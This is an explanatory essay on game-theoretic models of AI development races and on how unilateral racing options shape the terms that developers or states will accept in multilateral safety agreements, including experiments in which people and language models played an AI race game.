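# How unilateral racing options shape multilateral AI safety agreements

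## Fallback payoffs, agreements and the option to race

In an AI safety agreement, several AI developers or states accept common limits on how fast or how far they develop AI. Each party can refuse to sign, or sign and later leave or cheat. The terms a party will accept therefore depend on what it expects to get without an agreement. For a leading developer or state, having no agreement usually means developing AI at full speed against rivals who do the same. Economists study the same dependence in wage talks and trade deals, where neither side accepts less than it could get by walking away.

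Suppose two AI developers, A and B, have models of about equal strength, and their executives meet to discuss a common slowdown. For a year, neither company would train a more capable model, and both would move staff and computers into safety research. Before the second meeting, each board asks what its company would get if the talks failed. B would train its next model, and A would have to follow. Both would spend heavily, and the chance that one of them builds a system it cannot control would rise. A's board therefore has to compare the slowdown with this race, rather than with A's current position of a good product and about half the market. B's board makes the same comparison and will reject any draft that leaves B worse off than the race would.

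Real companies have come fairly close to this position. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, both called for limits on AI development on 30 November 2026. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI wrote that its pause in September had come at "a real competitive cost" and that it did not know whether other laboratories kept comparable standards.

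A party's *fallback payoff*, known in bargaining theory as the disagreement payoff, is what it expects to get if talks fail. Because it is an expectation, two boards can disagree about it, and a board can be wrong about its own. A party's *racing option* is its ability to develop AI at full speed on its own, regardless of what it has said it will do. A company with a strong racing option can still have a poor fallback payoff if its rivals are just as able and the race between them is dangerous.

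A *consortium* is a group of developers or states that accept common limits on AI development or develop AI jointly. It can form only if it meets the *participation condition*, that each member expects at least its fallback payoff from joining. It can last only if it also meets the *compliance condition*, that each member does better by keeping to the terms than by secretly racing. An agreement can meet the first condition and fail the second. For example, A and B may both sign because they sincerely prefer a common slowdown to a race, but each may then notice that, while the other holds back, it would gain most by restarting training in a data centre that no inspector knows about.

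### The four outcomes

Suppose each party can either race or hold back. Holding back may mean stopping work on more capable models or merely *pacing*, which means deliberately developing more slowly than is technically possible so that safety work can keep up. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), stresses in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that pacing does not mean halting model training. With two parties, there are four possible outcomes. In the table, A's payoff comes first in each cell.

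| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | C, C | S, T |
| A races | T, S | R, R |

C is a party's payoff when both hold back. Both keep their relative positions while the danger falls. Amodei similarly argues that coordinated pacing would allow more time for safety work without developers losing their commercial advantage. When one party races and the other holds back, the one that races gets T and the other gets S. R is a party's payoff when both race, although game theory textbooks often use R for the *reward* of mutual cooperation.

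*Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), models two countries that each decide whether to pause frontier AI or advance it, and calculates the four payoffs from a few quantities. Surviving is worth 1 to each country. Strategic control, roughly the dominant position that the most capable AI would bring, is worth a further 4 to a country that has all of it. If both pause or both race, each has half the control, worth 2. If one races and the other never responds, the racer gets all the control and the other gets only the value of surviving.

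Against this stand the risk and the costs. The *catastrophe probability* is the chance that AI development ends in a disaster that destroys the value of winning for every party. In the example it is 10 percent if neither country races, 20 percent if one does and 40 percent if both do. A catastrophe wipes out survival and control for both countries, including the one that held back. Racing costs a country 0.8 and pausing costs it 0.2, and it bears that cost whether or not the catastrophe happens. A country's payoff is then

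(1 − catastrophe probability) × (survival + its share of control × 4) − cost,

which gives the following.

| Outcome for one country | Catastrophe probability | Value if no catastrophe | Cost | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back (C) | 10% | 1 + 2 = 3 | 0.2 | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 |
| It alone races (T) | 20% | 1 + 4 = 5 | 0.8 | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2 |
| Both race (R) | 40% | 1 + 2 = 3 | 0.8 | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0 |
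| It alone holds back (S) | 20% | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6 |

The differences between these payoffs matter more than their levels. Moving from a race to mutual restraint gains each country 1.5, of which 0.9 comes from lower risk and 0.6 from money saved. Moving from mutual restraint to racing alone gains the racer 0.7. Sole control adds 2 to its stake, worth 1.8 at a 90 percent chance of survival, but the extra ten points of risk on a total stake of 5 subtract 0.5 and the extra spending subtracts 0.6. A country whose rival is already racing gains 0.4 by racing too. It recovers half the control, worth 1.2 after allowing for the risk, but loses 0.8 to development costs and the added danger to its own survival.

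These numbers are illustrative. Gan writes that no evidence guides the values put on survival and control. The catastrophe probabilities in this game are also chosen inputs, and a separate simulation in the same paper puts the risk at 80 percent when both countries race at full speed. The payoffs are plain averages over good and bad outcomes, which assumes that governments are indifferent to risk itself. Gan's parties are countries; for two companies, the same variables would stand for profit and influence over the industry, and there is no reason to expect the same values. The example is useful for seeing how a change in one factor affects the parties' incentives, and in which direction.

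### Prisoner's dilemma and trust dilemma

With these payoffs, T > C > R > S, which makes the situation a *prisoner's dilemma*. If B holds back, A gets 3.2 by racing and 2.5 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1.0 by racing and 0.6 by holding back. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both end up with 1.0, although both could have had 2.5 by holding back. Mutual racing is the only *Nash equilibrium*, the only combination of choices where neither party gains by changing its own choice alone. Journalists have also called the companies' situation a prisoner's dilemma, as in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

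If C is above T and R is still above S, a party prefers to race if the other races but to hold back if the other holds back. This is a *trust dilemma*. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race between states to build artificial superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks) has this form, because the dangers of the race also threaten the state that wins it. The paper's illustrative payoffs are 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for holding back alone. (Its printed table matches its text only if one reads the column player's payoff first.) A trust dilemma has two Nash equilibria, one in which both parties hold back and one in which both race. Both prefer the first, but doubt about each other can keep them from reaching it.

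How much doubt is too much follows from the payoffs. Let q be the probability that A gives to B's holding back. Holding back is A's better choice when

q × (C − T) ≥ (1 − q) × (R − S).

The left side is what A gains by holding back if B does the same, and the right side is what A loses by holding back if B races, each weighted by its probability. With Katzke and Futerman's numbers, A needs q to be at least one ninth, or about 11 percent. This threshold is very low because racing alone is worth so little in their trust dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, C − T is negative, so no value of q satisfies the inequality, and A prefers to race even if it is certain that B will hold back.

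Changing one number in Gan's example can turn the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma. Suppose that one reckless developer is as dangerous as two, so that the probability of catastrophe is 40 percent whether one country races or both do. Racing alone is then worth 0.6 × 5 − 0.8 = 2.2, less than the 2.5 from mutual restraint, and holding back alone is worth 0.4. The game becomes a trust dilemma once the probability of catastrophe when one country races exceeds 34 percent. At 40 percent, A needs to be at least two-thirds sure that B will hold back, a much stricter requirement than in Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma. A trust dilemma can therefore still be hard to solve. When holding back alone does a country serious harm and mutual restraint is only slightly better than racing alone, moderate suspicion is enough to start a race that neither party wants.

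The ordering affects compliance with an agreement. It does not affect the participation condition when failed talks mean a race, because C is above R in both orderings and both parties would rather sign than race each other. In a trust dilemma, members want to keep to the terms as long as they believe the others are doing so, and inspections serve mainly to support that belief. Katzke and Futerman suggest that a credible promise by one party to cooperate if the other does would be enough to bring the other in. In a prisoner's dilemma, inspections have the harder task of making secret racing unprofitable for a party that is already quite sure of its partner's restraint, usually by giving the partner time to find out and respond. Gan calculates how much monitoring that takes and when it becomes too expensive.

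It can be hard to tell the two situations apart from outside. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, quotes a leading AI company as expecting to "slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too. Taken literally, this describes a trust dilemma, in which the company prefers to hold back if the others do. But a company in a prisoner's dilemma could sincerely make the same offer if it thought the others would hold back only if it did, because it prefers mutual restraint (2.5) to a race among all developers (1.0). The temptation to race alone for 3.2 would arise only after the others had stopped. Which ordering of payoffs fits AI is disputed, and the answer depends mostly on what a lone racer could expect to win.

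### When the talks collapse and when one party leaves

A party's payoff without an agreement depends on what the others do, and people who argue about AI agreements often confuse two cases. If the talks collapse, everyone races and each party gets R. If one party leaves or never joins while the others keep holding back, that party gets T. In the running example, R is 1.0, T is 3.2, and the agreement is worth 2.5. A party therefore has good reason to sign if it expects everyone to race otherwise, but good reason to stay out if it expects the others to hold back without it.

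In Gan's game, the leading country proposes terms and the follower accepts or refuses. If the follower refuses, both countries race. The fallback payoff is therefore R, and each country could give up as much as 1.5 to inspections and other burdens of membership before it would prefer no agreement. A negotiator who threatened to walk out and pointed to the 3.2 would be bluffing or confused, because a country gets that payoff only if the other keeps to the pause, and in this game the other races after a refusal.

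Compliance requires a different comparison, because a party that races in secret hopes to get T while its partner is still holding back. Using R for both signing and compliance would lead to the mistaken conclusion that every signatory will comply, since 2.5 is greater than 1.0. Using T for both would wrongly imply that nobody will ever sign. With prisoner's dilemma payoffs and no monitoring, both parties would sign if they expected the terms to hold, but neither would then comply.

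How long a lone racer receives the payoff T depends on the other party. That party gets 0.6 by continuing to hold back and 1.0 by racing again, so it will restart if it learns of the departure in time, and the leaver's payoff will fall from 3.2 to 1.0. Between two developers who watch each other closely, leaving the agreement openly therefore has nearly the same result as its collapse. The results differ when the departure is secret, when the head start is already decisive by the time anyone notices, or when the consortium has many members and the rest see enough benefit in their own restraint to continue without the one that left.

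## What racing ahead is worth to a developer or a state

A party valuing its option to race has to estimate its chance of finishing first, the winner's advantage over the runner-up, the value of coming second, and the probability and severity of a catastrophe that would strike everyone. In the running example, each country gets half of strategic control when both race, which can also be read as an even chance of winning all of it. On that reading, coming second is worth 1, for survival alone, and a catastrophe is worth 0. Two governments could accept every formula in the example and still value the race differently, because one expects to win or believes that coming second would mean subjection.

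### How a shrinking lead lowers safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presents an early formal model of an AI race. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) restates it as follows. Each competitor has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that its system causes no disaster. Safety work slows development, so a competitor's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. The value of losing to a safe winner depends on *enmity*, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how bad a rival's victory is compared with a disaster. At an enmity of 0.8, the loser gets 0.2.

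Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by a lead d. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can accept second place and get (1 − enmity) × s. Or it can overtake by cutting its own safety to just under s − d, which gives it a payoff of about s − d. Second place is the better choice for the runner-up as long as

s ≤ d / enmity.

The leader can therefore maintain a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. At an enmity of 0.8, a lead of 0.4 allows a safety level of 0.5. If the lead shrinks to 0.2, safety falls to 0.25 and the chance of disaster rises to 75 percent.

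In that last case, the race is worth 0.25 to the leader and 0.05 to the runner-up. An agreement that preserved their order and required full safety would raise those values to 1 and 0.2. But a leader whose lead is at least as large as the enmity gains nothing from such an agreement, because it can already develop with full safety and still win.

In the model by Armstrong and his co-authors, two perfectly matched rivals keep undercutting each other on safety until disaster is certain. This result depends on the strong assumptions that the slightest edge in score wins the whole race and that a disaster is never worse than the worst defeat. Under the second assumption, a losing competitor at maximum enmity has nothing to lose by taking more risk. The model also shows that overall risk can rise when competitors know more about their positions in the race, which complicates any agreement that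 relies on openness.

### When a frontrunner would rather pause

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint, allow a catastrophe to be much worse than a defeat. Two states each choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing. Four variables determine which they prefer:

- The *capability gap* is the frontrunner's lead over the laggard.
- The *winner's advantage*, W, runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe defeat 1 − W.
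- The *cost of losing control*, K, falls on both states. (Roussel and colleagues call it C, which already stands for the payoff from mutual restraint.)
- *Technological uncertainty*, σ, measures how loosely the capability gap predicts the winner.

A pausing state's system never causes a catastrophe, while a racing state that wins has a 15 percent chance of causing one. If both states race or both pause, the frontrunner wins with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−gap/σ)). A state that races while the other pauses multiplies its odds of winning by e^(0.15/σ).

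Take two equal states, with W at 1 and σ at 0.1, the values that Roussel and colleagues use in their main illustration. If both pause, each has an even chance of a win worth 1, so its payoff is 0.5. If one of them races instead, its odds rise from 1 to about 4.5, and its chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent. A win now brings 1 with probability 0.85 and −K with probability 0.15, and a defeat still brings 0. Racing is therefore worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15K), which equals 0.5 when K is about 1.59. Above that cost, each state prefers to pause if the other does. In general, a state prefers to answer a pause with a pause when

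K ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × (the rival's chance of winning if both pause) − 1.

A K of 1.59 means that the drop in value from a safe defeat to a catastrophe is about 1.6 times the drop from victory to defeat. The threshold falls to 0.39 for a frontrunner with a gap of 0.1, whose rival would win only 27 percent of the time, and rises to 2.79 for the laggard.

A second formula in the appendix gives the cost at which a state would pause even though its rival is racing. At parity this is 8.86. The two thresholds of the two states together produce four situations. In *Preemption* both states race. In *Trust*, which corresponds to the trust dilemma, mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable. In *Subversion* the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races, and in *Safe Harmony* both pause. With the same W and σ, the formulas give these ranges of K:

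| Capability gap | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | below 1.59 | 1.59 to 8.86 | none | above 8.86 |
| 0.1 | below 2.79 | 2.79 to 4.31 | none | above 4.31 |
| 0.2 | below 1.35 | none | 1.35 to 3.56 | above 3.56 |

By Roussel and colleagues' formulas, a modest gap between two states can make a mutual pause harder to sustain than no gap would, although they describe Preemption as dominant when the states are nearly equal. At a cost of 2, equal states could sustain a mutual pause, but at a gap of 0.1 the laggard would break it, because it wins 27 percent of the time if both pause and 62 percent if it alone races. Once the frontrunner expects this, it does better to race too. Whoever designs an agreement between such states may find that the laggard's option to race is harder to outweigh than the frontrunner's.

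The thresholds depend heavily on the inputs. For equal states, the first threshold is 1.59. It falls to 0.81 if the winner's advantage is 0.7 instead of 1, or to 0.76 if σ doubles. It would be 2.93 if racing carried a 5 percent risk instead of 15, and 0.58 at 30 percent. Roussel and colleagues base their 15 percent on surveys of AI researchers, including one in which between 38 and 51 percent of respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance of extremely bad outcomes. Those researchers were estimating the danger of advanced AI as a whole, but the model's input should be the extra danger from racing rather than pausing, which the surveys did not measure.

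States act on perceived costs, and Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost of losing control is rising. They cite the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, a poll in which 61 percent of Americans saw AI as a risk to humanity, and the declaration on catastrophic risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that November. This evidence shows concern, but not how K compares with the value of winning, and perceptions of that value may be rising too. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) report in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that President Trump declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" in September 2026.

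### Shared ruin and the "suicide region"

In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a high enough cost of catastrophe always makes both states pause. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the opposite conclusion about the last stage of a race, when either of two parties could deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do all human cognitive work. The party that deploys first is the leader and the other is the follower. In a race where the winner takes everything, their expected payoffs are

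leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: −(1 − π)D

where π is the probability that the system is safe, V the value of the prize, D the cost of ruin to each party, and I the cost of deployment.

Suppose V is 5, π is 0.6, D is 10 and I is 1. The leader's expected payoff is 3 − 4 − 1 = −2, and the follower's is −4. Deploying first loses on average, but being second is worse, so each party hurries to deploy. If D doubles to 20, the payoffs become −6 and −8. Leading is still better by 2, because (1 − π)D is subtracted from both payoffs and cancels out of the comparison.

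With these numbers, a party wants to deploy first if the prize is worth more than I/π, or 1.67, but it can expect a net gain only if the prize is worth more than 8.33. Tan calls the range between these values the *suicide region*. A larger D widens it by raising the upper limit (to 15 if D is 20) without changing the lower one. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a state that refrains from striking first can expect to survive, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive.

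The cancellation holds only if the rival is certain to deploy when the party waits, and the chance of disaster is the same whichever of them deploys. Suppose the rival would instead deploy with probability r, and that otherwise nobody deploys and both get 0. In the first example, waiting is then worth −4r on average, which is better than the −2 from deploying whenever r is below one half. If D doubles, waiting is worth −8r and deploying −6, so waiting is better unless the party is more than 75 percent sure that its rival will deploy. The size of the disaster now affects the decision. An agreement that makes each party less sure that the other will deploy can therefore restore the deterrent that Tan finds missing.

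The cancellation can also fail because two racers are more dangerous than one. Suppose that in the running example, each country loses an extra amount X in a catastrophe, on top of everything it had. A country whose rival is racing then gets 1.0 − 0.4X by racing and 0.6 − 0.2X by holding back, so it should race only if X is below 2. If a second racer added no danger, the catastrophe probability would be 40 percent either way, and the country would get 1.0 − 0.4X by racing and 0.4 − 0.4X by holding back. X would then drop out of the comparison, as in Tan's model.

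Tan also considers parties that trust their own safety work more than their rival's. If the party in the first example believes that its rival's system has only a 0.5 probability of being safe, following is worth −5, and its advantage from leading grows from 2 to 3. Tan calls the difference the *saviour premium*, and sees this reasoning in how Amodei, Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman have justified their companies' part in the race. Here a larger D makes the party more eager to deploy. By the same formula, a party that thought its own system was more dangerous than its rival's would be more reluctant, but few developers are likely to believe that.

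The cancellation also fails if a penalty falls only on the party that deploys, or if there is proof that the rival cannot deploy for some time. However, Tan warns that such openness could set off a sprint near the end, when a laggard sees that the other side is almost ready.

The suicide region deserves more weight the closer a race is to that last stage. Tan acknowledges that mutual restraint is stable in a model by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon when the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the first mover's advantage. He attributes the difference between their result and his to timing, since they model the choice before a race begins and he models deployment once it is under way. He considers his result consistent with the acceleration of American and Chinese AI development in 2024 and 2025 amid growing warnings. OpenAI's costly pause in September 2026 fits it less well, although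 OpenAI was not deciding whether to deploy a system that would end the race.

### Whether a lead would be decisive

The case for racing usually starts from the belief that the first state with superintelligence would dominate all others. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom Katzke and Futerman quote, expects "a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". On this view, a state cannot accept coming second, so it has to race if it doubts that its rival will hold back.

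Katzke and Futerman accept that superintelligence could be decisive, but see this as a reason not to race. To be decisive, they argue, it would have to bring a sudden leap in military capability, since rivals could keep pace with gradual gains, and it would have to defeat nuclear deterrence. A nuclear-armed rival that saw such a system coming would have reason to attack the data centres before it was finished. In theory, the risk of losing control is also highest when capability leaps suddenly. And if the project succeeded, the few people in charge of the system would hold a decisive advantage over their own country as well. Because a state would have to get past all three dangers to benefit from winning, Katzke and Futerman rate racing alone far below mutual restraint.

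Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma also depends on *defensive realism*, the theory that states seek survival and security rather than dominance. Such a state gains little from being far ahead of a rival that has stopped, but a government that wants supremacy for its own sake, or a company that wants the market, gains a great deal.

The table below uses the running example to show how much depends on this, varying the value of full strategic control while keeping the value of survival at 1. The first results column uses the original 20 percent probability of catastrophe for a lone racer. The second uses 40 percent, which assumes that a lone racer is as dangerous as two.

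| Value of full control | Lone racer's risk 20% | Lone racer's risk 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both hold back | Both hold back |
| 2.5 | Chicken | Trust dilemma |
| 4 | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
| 7 | Prisoner's dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma |

*Chicken* is a game in which each party wants to race if the other holds back, and to hold back if the other races. With the lower risk, no value of control produces a trust dilemma. With the higher risk, values between 2 and 6 produce one, and above 6 a party would want to race even if the other held back. People who disagree about the type of game therefore often disagree about the value of control and the danger a developer creates by racing alone. That danger is especially uncertain. Katzke and Futerman have good reasons to think it high, but they also say that competitive pressure makes a race more dangerous, and a lone racer would be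 under less pressure.

Even a state that cares only about survival may race if it distrusts its rival. Katzke and Futerman give the example of a United States that sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence. It also sees a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. China might then lose control of the system or use it to gain dominance, and the United States considers either outcome as bad as losing control of its own. It therefore builds, because that is the smaller risk. It would hold back if it trusted an agreement to reduce the chance of China building one to below 10 percent.

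Other critics of racing deny that the prize is so large. Roussel and colleagues say that a 2025 paper by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raises important challenges to the assumption that winning brings a decisive advantage. In a later article with Rendall, the two philosophers collect several reasons to doubt it. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. Others expect espionage to erase any lead quickly, and new ideas still have to go through procurement and production before they change the balance of power. Rendall and colleagues add that at most one side can win, that the winner might not be the United States, and that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

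One of the two criticisms assumes that a lead would be decisive, so racing for it invites attack and loss of control. The other assumes that it would not be, so there is less to race for and second place is bearable. But a lead could also be valuable without being decisive, such as one that brings a year of higher profits or better military logistics. That lead may still be worth having, and the dangers that Katzke and Futerman associate with a decisive lead would be weaker. A prisoner's dilemma seems most plausible in this case, which is also closer to the situation of companies than a contest for world dominance is.

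A false belief that a lead would be decisive can still start a race. Rendall and colleagues point out that states may become quick to attack in a crisis even if their fear of a first strike is unjustified. AI capabilities are also harder to count than missiles, so two governments can look at the same evidence and both conclude that they are ahead, or both conclude that they are falling behind.

### Experiments with people and language models

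These models assume that parties calculate correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a race for money. They recruited 471 participants online, of whom 340 finished, and analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 of them. Each participant played a company competing with one other. In every round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. After the fifth round, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player further ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize.

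Unsafe choices raised the risk of a setback that would wipe out everything the winner had earned in the race. A player who always chose Unsafe faced a risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group, and a player who chose it half the time faced half that risk. Over an average race of nine rounds, two players who always chose Safe could expect about 59 units each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 61 each in the 10 percent group, 27 in the 60 percent group and 7 in the 90 percent group. Racing therefore left both players worse off than if both had chosen Safe only in the two higher-risk groups.

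Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han registered predictions that people would play more safely at 90 percent than at 60, and that their general attitude to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. Participants chose Unsafe often in every group. However, they were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so, with odds about 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the statistical model.

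The evidence for the effect in the title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, a player who was a full step further behind had about a third higher odds of choosing Unsafe. This association was barely significant (p = 0.048), and only in a model that also adjusted for each player's first move. Without that adjustment, the p-value was 0.113. After a player's own Unsafe move, being further behind tended to go with lower odds of choosing Unsafe again. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their planned tests had failed, and they caution that the associations do not establish causes.

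The result about rivals' moves fits the idea that one player's racing prompts others to race, as in a trust dilemma. But the setback in this game struck only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment cannot test Tan's cancellation or the effect of a shared catastrophe. The players also had no boards, investors or regulators, could not talk to each other, and had no agreement to sign. A person deciding alone over a £2 prize may weigh a lead quite differently from a company with billions invested.

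In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, people had chosen Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The rate was 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5, and between 73 and 83 percent for three Gemini models. GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, at 54 percent, but the distribution of its move sequences differed from that of the human players.

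In races with three to five players, the effect of falling behind depended on the prompt. With no description of the company's executive, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 33 percent of decisions when it was last and 20 percent when it was leading. When the prompt described an executive with a strong appetite for risk, the model chose Unsafe less often when last (50 percent) than when leading (63 percent). Pham and colleagues also tested whether a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, could follow the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but correctly worked out the next state of the race only 22 percent of the time and the expected payoff only 17 percent of the time. That audit did not cover the models in the main comparison, but it shows that a model can make plausible moves without calculating what racing is worth. Pham and colleagues call their findings exploratory and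 limit them to the models, prompts and settings they tested, so we can't infer from them how a real developer's executives would respond to losing their lead.

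## The range of risk that a consortium's members will accept

The option to race sets an upper and a lower limit on the risk that a consortium's members will accept. If the consortium's plan is too dangerous, its members expect to do better by racing one another. They may also prefer to race if the plan removes almost all of the danger by waiting for many years, because they may lose more from the delay than they gain from the extra safety. The *acceptable range* between these limits is the set of catastrophe probabilities at which every member still prefers the consortium to racing.

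Both limits follow from the participation condition. Let p be the probability that the consortium's plan ends in catastrophe at any point in its course, V the value a member enjoys if it does not, and d(p) the cost to that member of the delay that brings the risk down to p. A catastrophe destroys V, so the member joins if

(1 − p)V − d(p) ≥ R.

As before, R is the payoff when everyone races.

In the running example, V is 3 for a member with half of the control. The example has no formula for the loss from delay, so we use d(p) = 0.02/p, an illustration not based on a published estimate. With this formula, the loss is larger for safer plans. At a risk of 10 percent, it is 0.2, the same as the loss from pausing in Gan's agreement game, so the consortium is again worth 2.5 to each member.

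Setting the two sides of the condition equal and multiplying by p gives

3p² − (3 − R)p + 0.02 = 0.

The smaller solution is the floor and the larger one is the ceiling. With R at 1.00, they are about 1.0 percent and 66 percent. A member expects 2.97 from surviving and loses 1.97 to delay at the floor, while at the ceiling it expects 1.03 and loses 0.03. Either way it is left with 1.00, the same as it would get from racing. The member does best at a risk of about 8 percent, where the consortium is worth 2.51.

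A member with a better racing option accepts a narrower range of risk. The table shows a member that expects half of the control in a race, a leader that expects 70 percent, and a leader that expects 70 percent and also believes the race is half as dangerous.

| Expected share of control in a race | Believed risk of the race | R | Acceptable range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.00 | 1.0 to 66% |
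| 70% | 40% | 0.6 × 3.8 − 0.8 = 1.48 | 1.4 to 49% |
| 70% | 20% | 0.8 × 3.8 − 0.8 = 2.24 | 3.0 to 22% |

If R is above about 2.51, the range is empty, and the member would reject every plan that gives it half the control, however well the plan balanced risk against delay.

### How much safety delay can buy

The ceiling hardly depends on the formula for d(p), because a plan that risky involves little delay, but the floor depends on it heavily. Gan's simulation of a mutual pause gives some idea of the true shape of d(p). In the simulation, the risk is 80 percent if both countries race, 27 percent with a 12-month pause, 7 percent with 24 months, 2.3 percent with 36 and 1.5 percent with 48. Each halving of the risk takes six to eight months at first, but about 20 months by the end. These figures assume that the danger is over once the first country has AI that outperforms top human experts in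 every field. If the second country's programme continues to the same point and stays dangerous until then, a 24-month pause still leaves a risk of 79 percent.

Suppose that each halving of the risk, starting from 40 percent, leaves a member worse off by the same amount, 0.1. Two halvings then leave the member worse off by 0.2 and bring the risk to 10 percent, as before. The most optimistic leader in the table would accept any risk from 0.2 to 23 percent, instead of 3.0 to 22 percent. For the member with R at 1.00, the lowest acceptable risk would be almost zero. The claim that a consortium can be too safe for its members is therefore much weaker than the claim that it can be too dangerous.

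*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) shows how much a party's loss from delay depends on its patience. One policy in the paper puts safety research first and lowers the risk from 75 to 8 percent. Under it, customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years, but all of it over the first two. A company whose investors look only two years ahead would therefore see a far larger loss from such a delay than a government planning for decades. If the optimistic leader lost twice as much from delay (0.04/p), the range of risk it would accept would shrink to between 7.5 and 18 percent.

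A laboratory also loses less from a delay that its rivals share. In Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a racing laboratory accepts a month of delay only if this cuts the *hazard*, the chance of catastrophe per month, by at least 8.3 percent. That is 33 times the cut that would justify the same month under a common rule. So a laboratory's reluctance to slow down alone is a poor guide to how much delay it would accept if its rivals slowed down too.

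*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues for the ability to restrain AI development when safety requires it, but acknowledges that the drawbacks of the available options can outweigh their benefits.

### Where the members' ranges overlap

The consortium's plan must fall within every member's range. If members expect the same V and lose the same amount from delay, a higher R raises a member's floor and lowers its ceiling. The member with the most attractive racing option therefore has the narrowest range, which lies inside all the others and sets both limits for the consortium.

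Suppose that A, the optimistic leader, would accept a risk of 3.0 to 22 percent, and B, which expects an even race, would accept 1.0 to 66 percent. They can agree only on plans within A's range. A plan with a 30 percent risk is worth 2.03 to each of them. B would accept it because it expects only 1.00 from a race, but A expects 2.24 from a race and would refuse. A would also refuse a plan with a 2 percent risk, because the long delay lowers its value to 1.94.

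A's R of 2.24 depends on how risky A believes the race is and how much of the control it expects to win. If A put the risk of the race at 40 percent and were certain to win all of the control, R would be 2.2, and A would still accept a consortium with a risk between 2.8 and 24 percent. In this example, confidence in winning cannot by itself rule out an agreement if the member believes the race is dangerous enough. At a believed risk of 20 percent, however, a member that expects more than 78 percent of the control will reject every plan with equal shares. Evidence that the race is dangerous may therefore help an agreement more than evidence that the leader's advantage is small.

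A larger share of the consortium's gains can also widen the range of risk the leader will accept. If A gets 70 percent of the control within the consortium too, its V rises to 3.8 and its range grows from 3.0–22 percent to about 1.3–40 percent, while B's V falls to 2.2. At a risk of 10 percent, A's payoff rises from 2.5 to 3.22 and B's falls from 2.5 to 1.78.

B still gains from signing, because it expects only 1.00 from a race. But its range narrows to between 1.7 and 53 percent, so the two members' ranges now overlap from 1.7 to 40 percent. B sets the lower limit and A sets the upper limit, which can happen once members differ in what they get from the consortium. The new terms allow both safer and much more dangerous plans than before. The parties settle on a point within the overlap by bargaining.

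Unequal shares work only if the parties roughly agree about who is ahead. If A and B each expect to get 70 percent of the control by racing, at least one of them is wrong, and no division can give both that much.

### A more dangerous race widens the range

A more dangerous race lowers R, which makes members willing to join a more dangerous consortium. The next table varies the risk of the race for a member that expects half of the control whether it races or joins. In the second column, the consortium avoids the cost of racing (0.8). In the third, it incurs the same cost, which may be more realistic for a consortium that delays AI development but eventually completes it.

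| Risk if both race | Acceptable range, racing cost saved | Acceptable range, same cost paid |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.5 to 45% | 4.2 to 16% |
| 40% | 1.0 to 66% | 1.7 to 38% |
| 60% | 0.8 to 86% | 1.1 to 59% |

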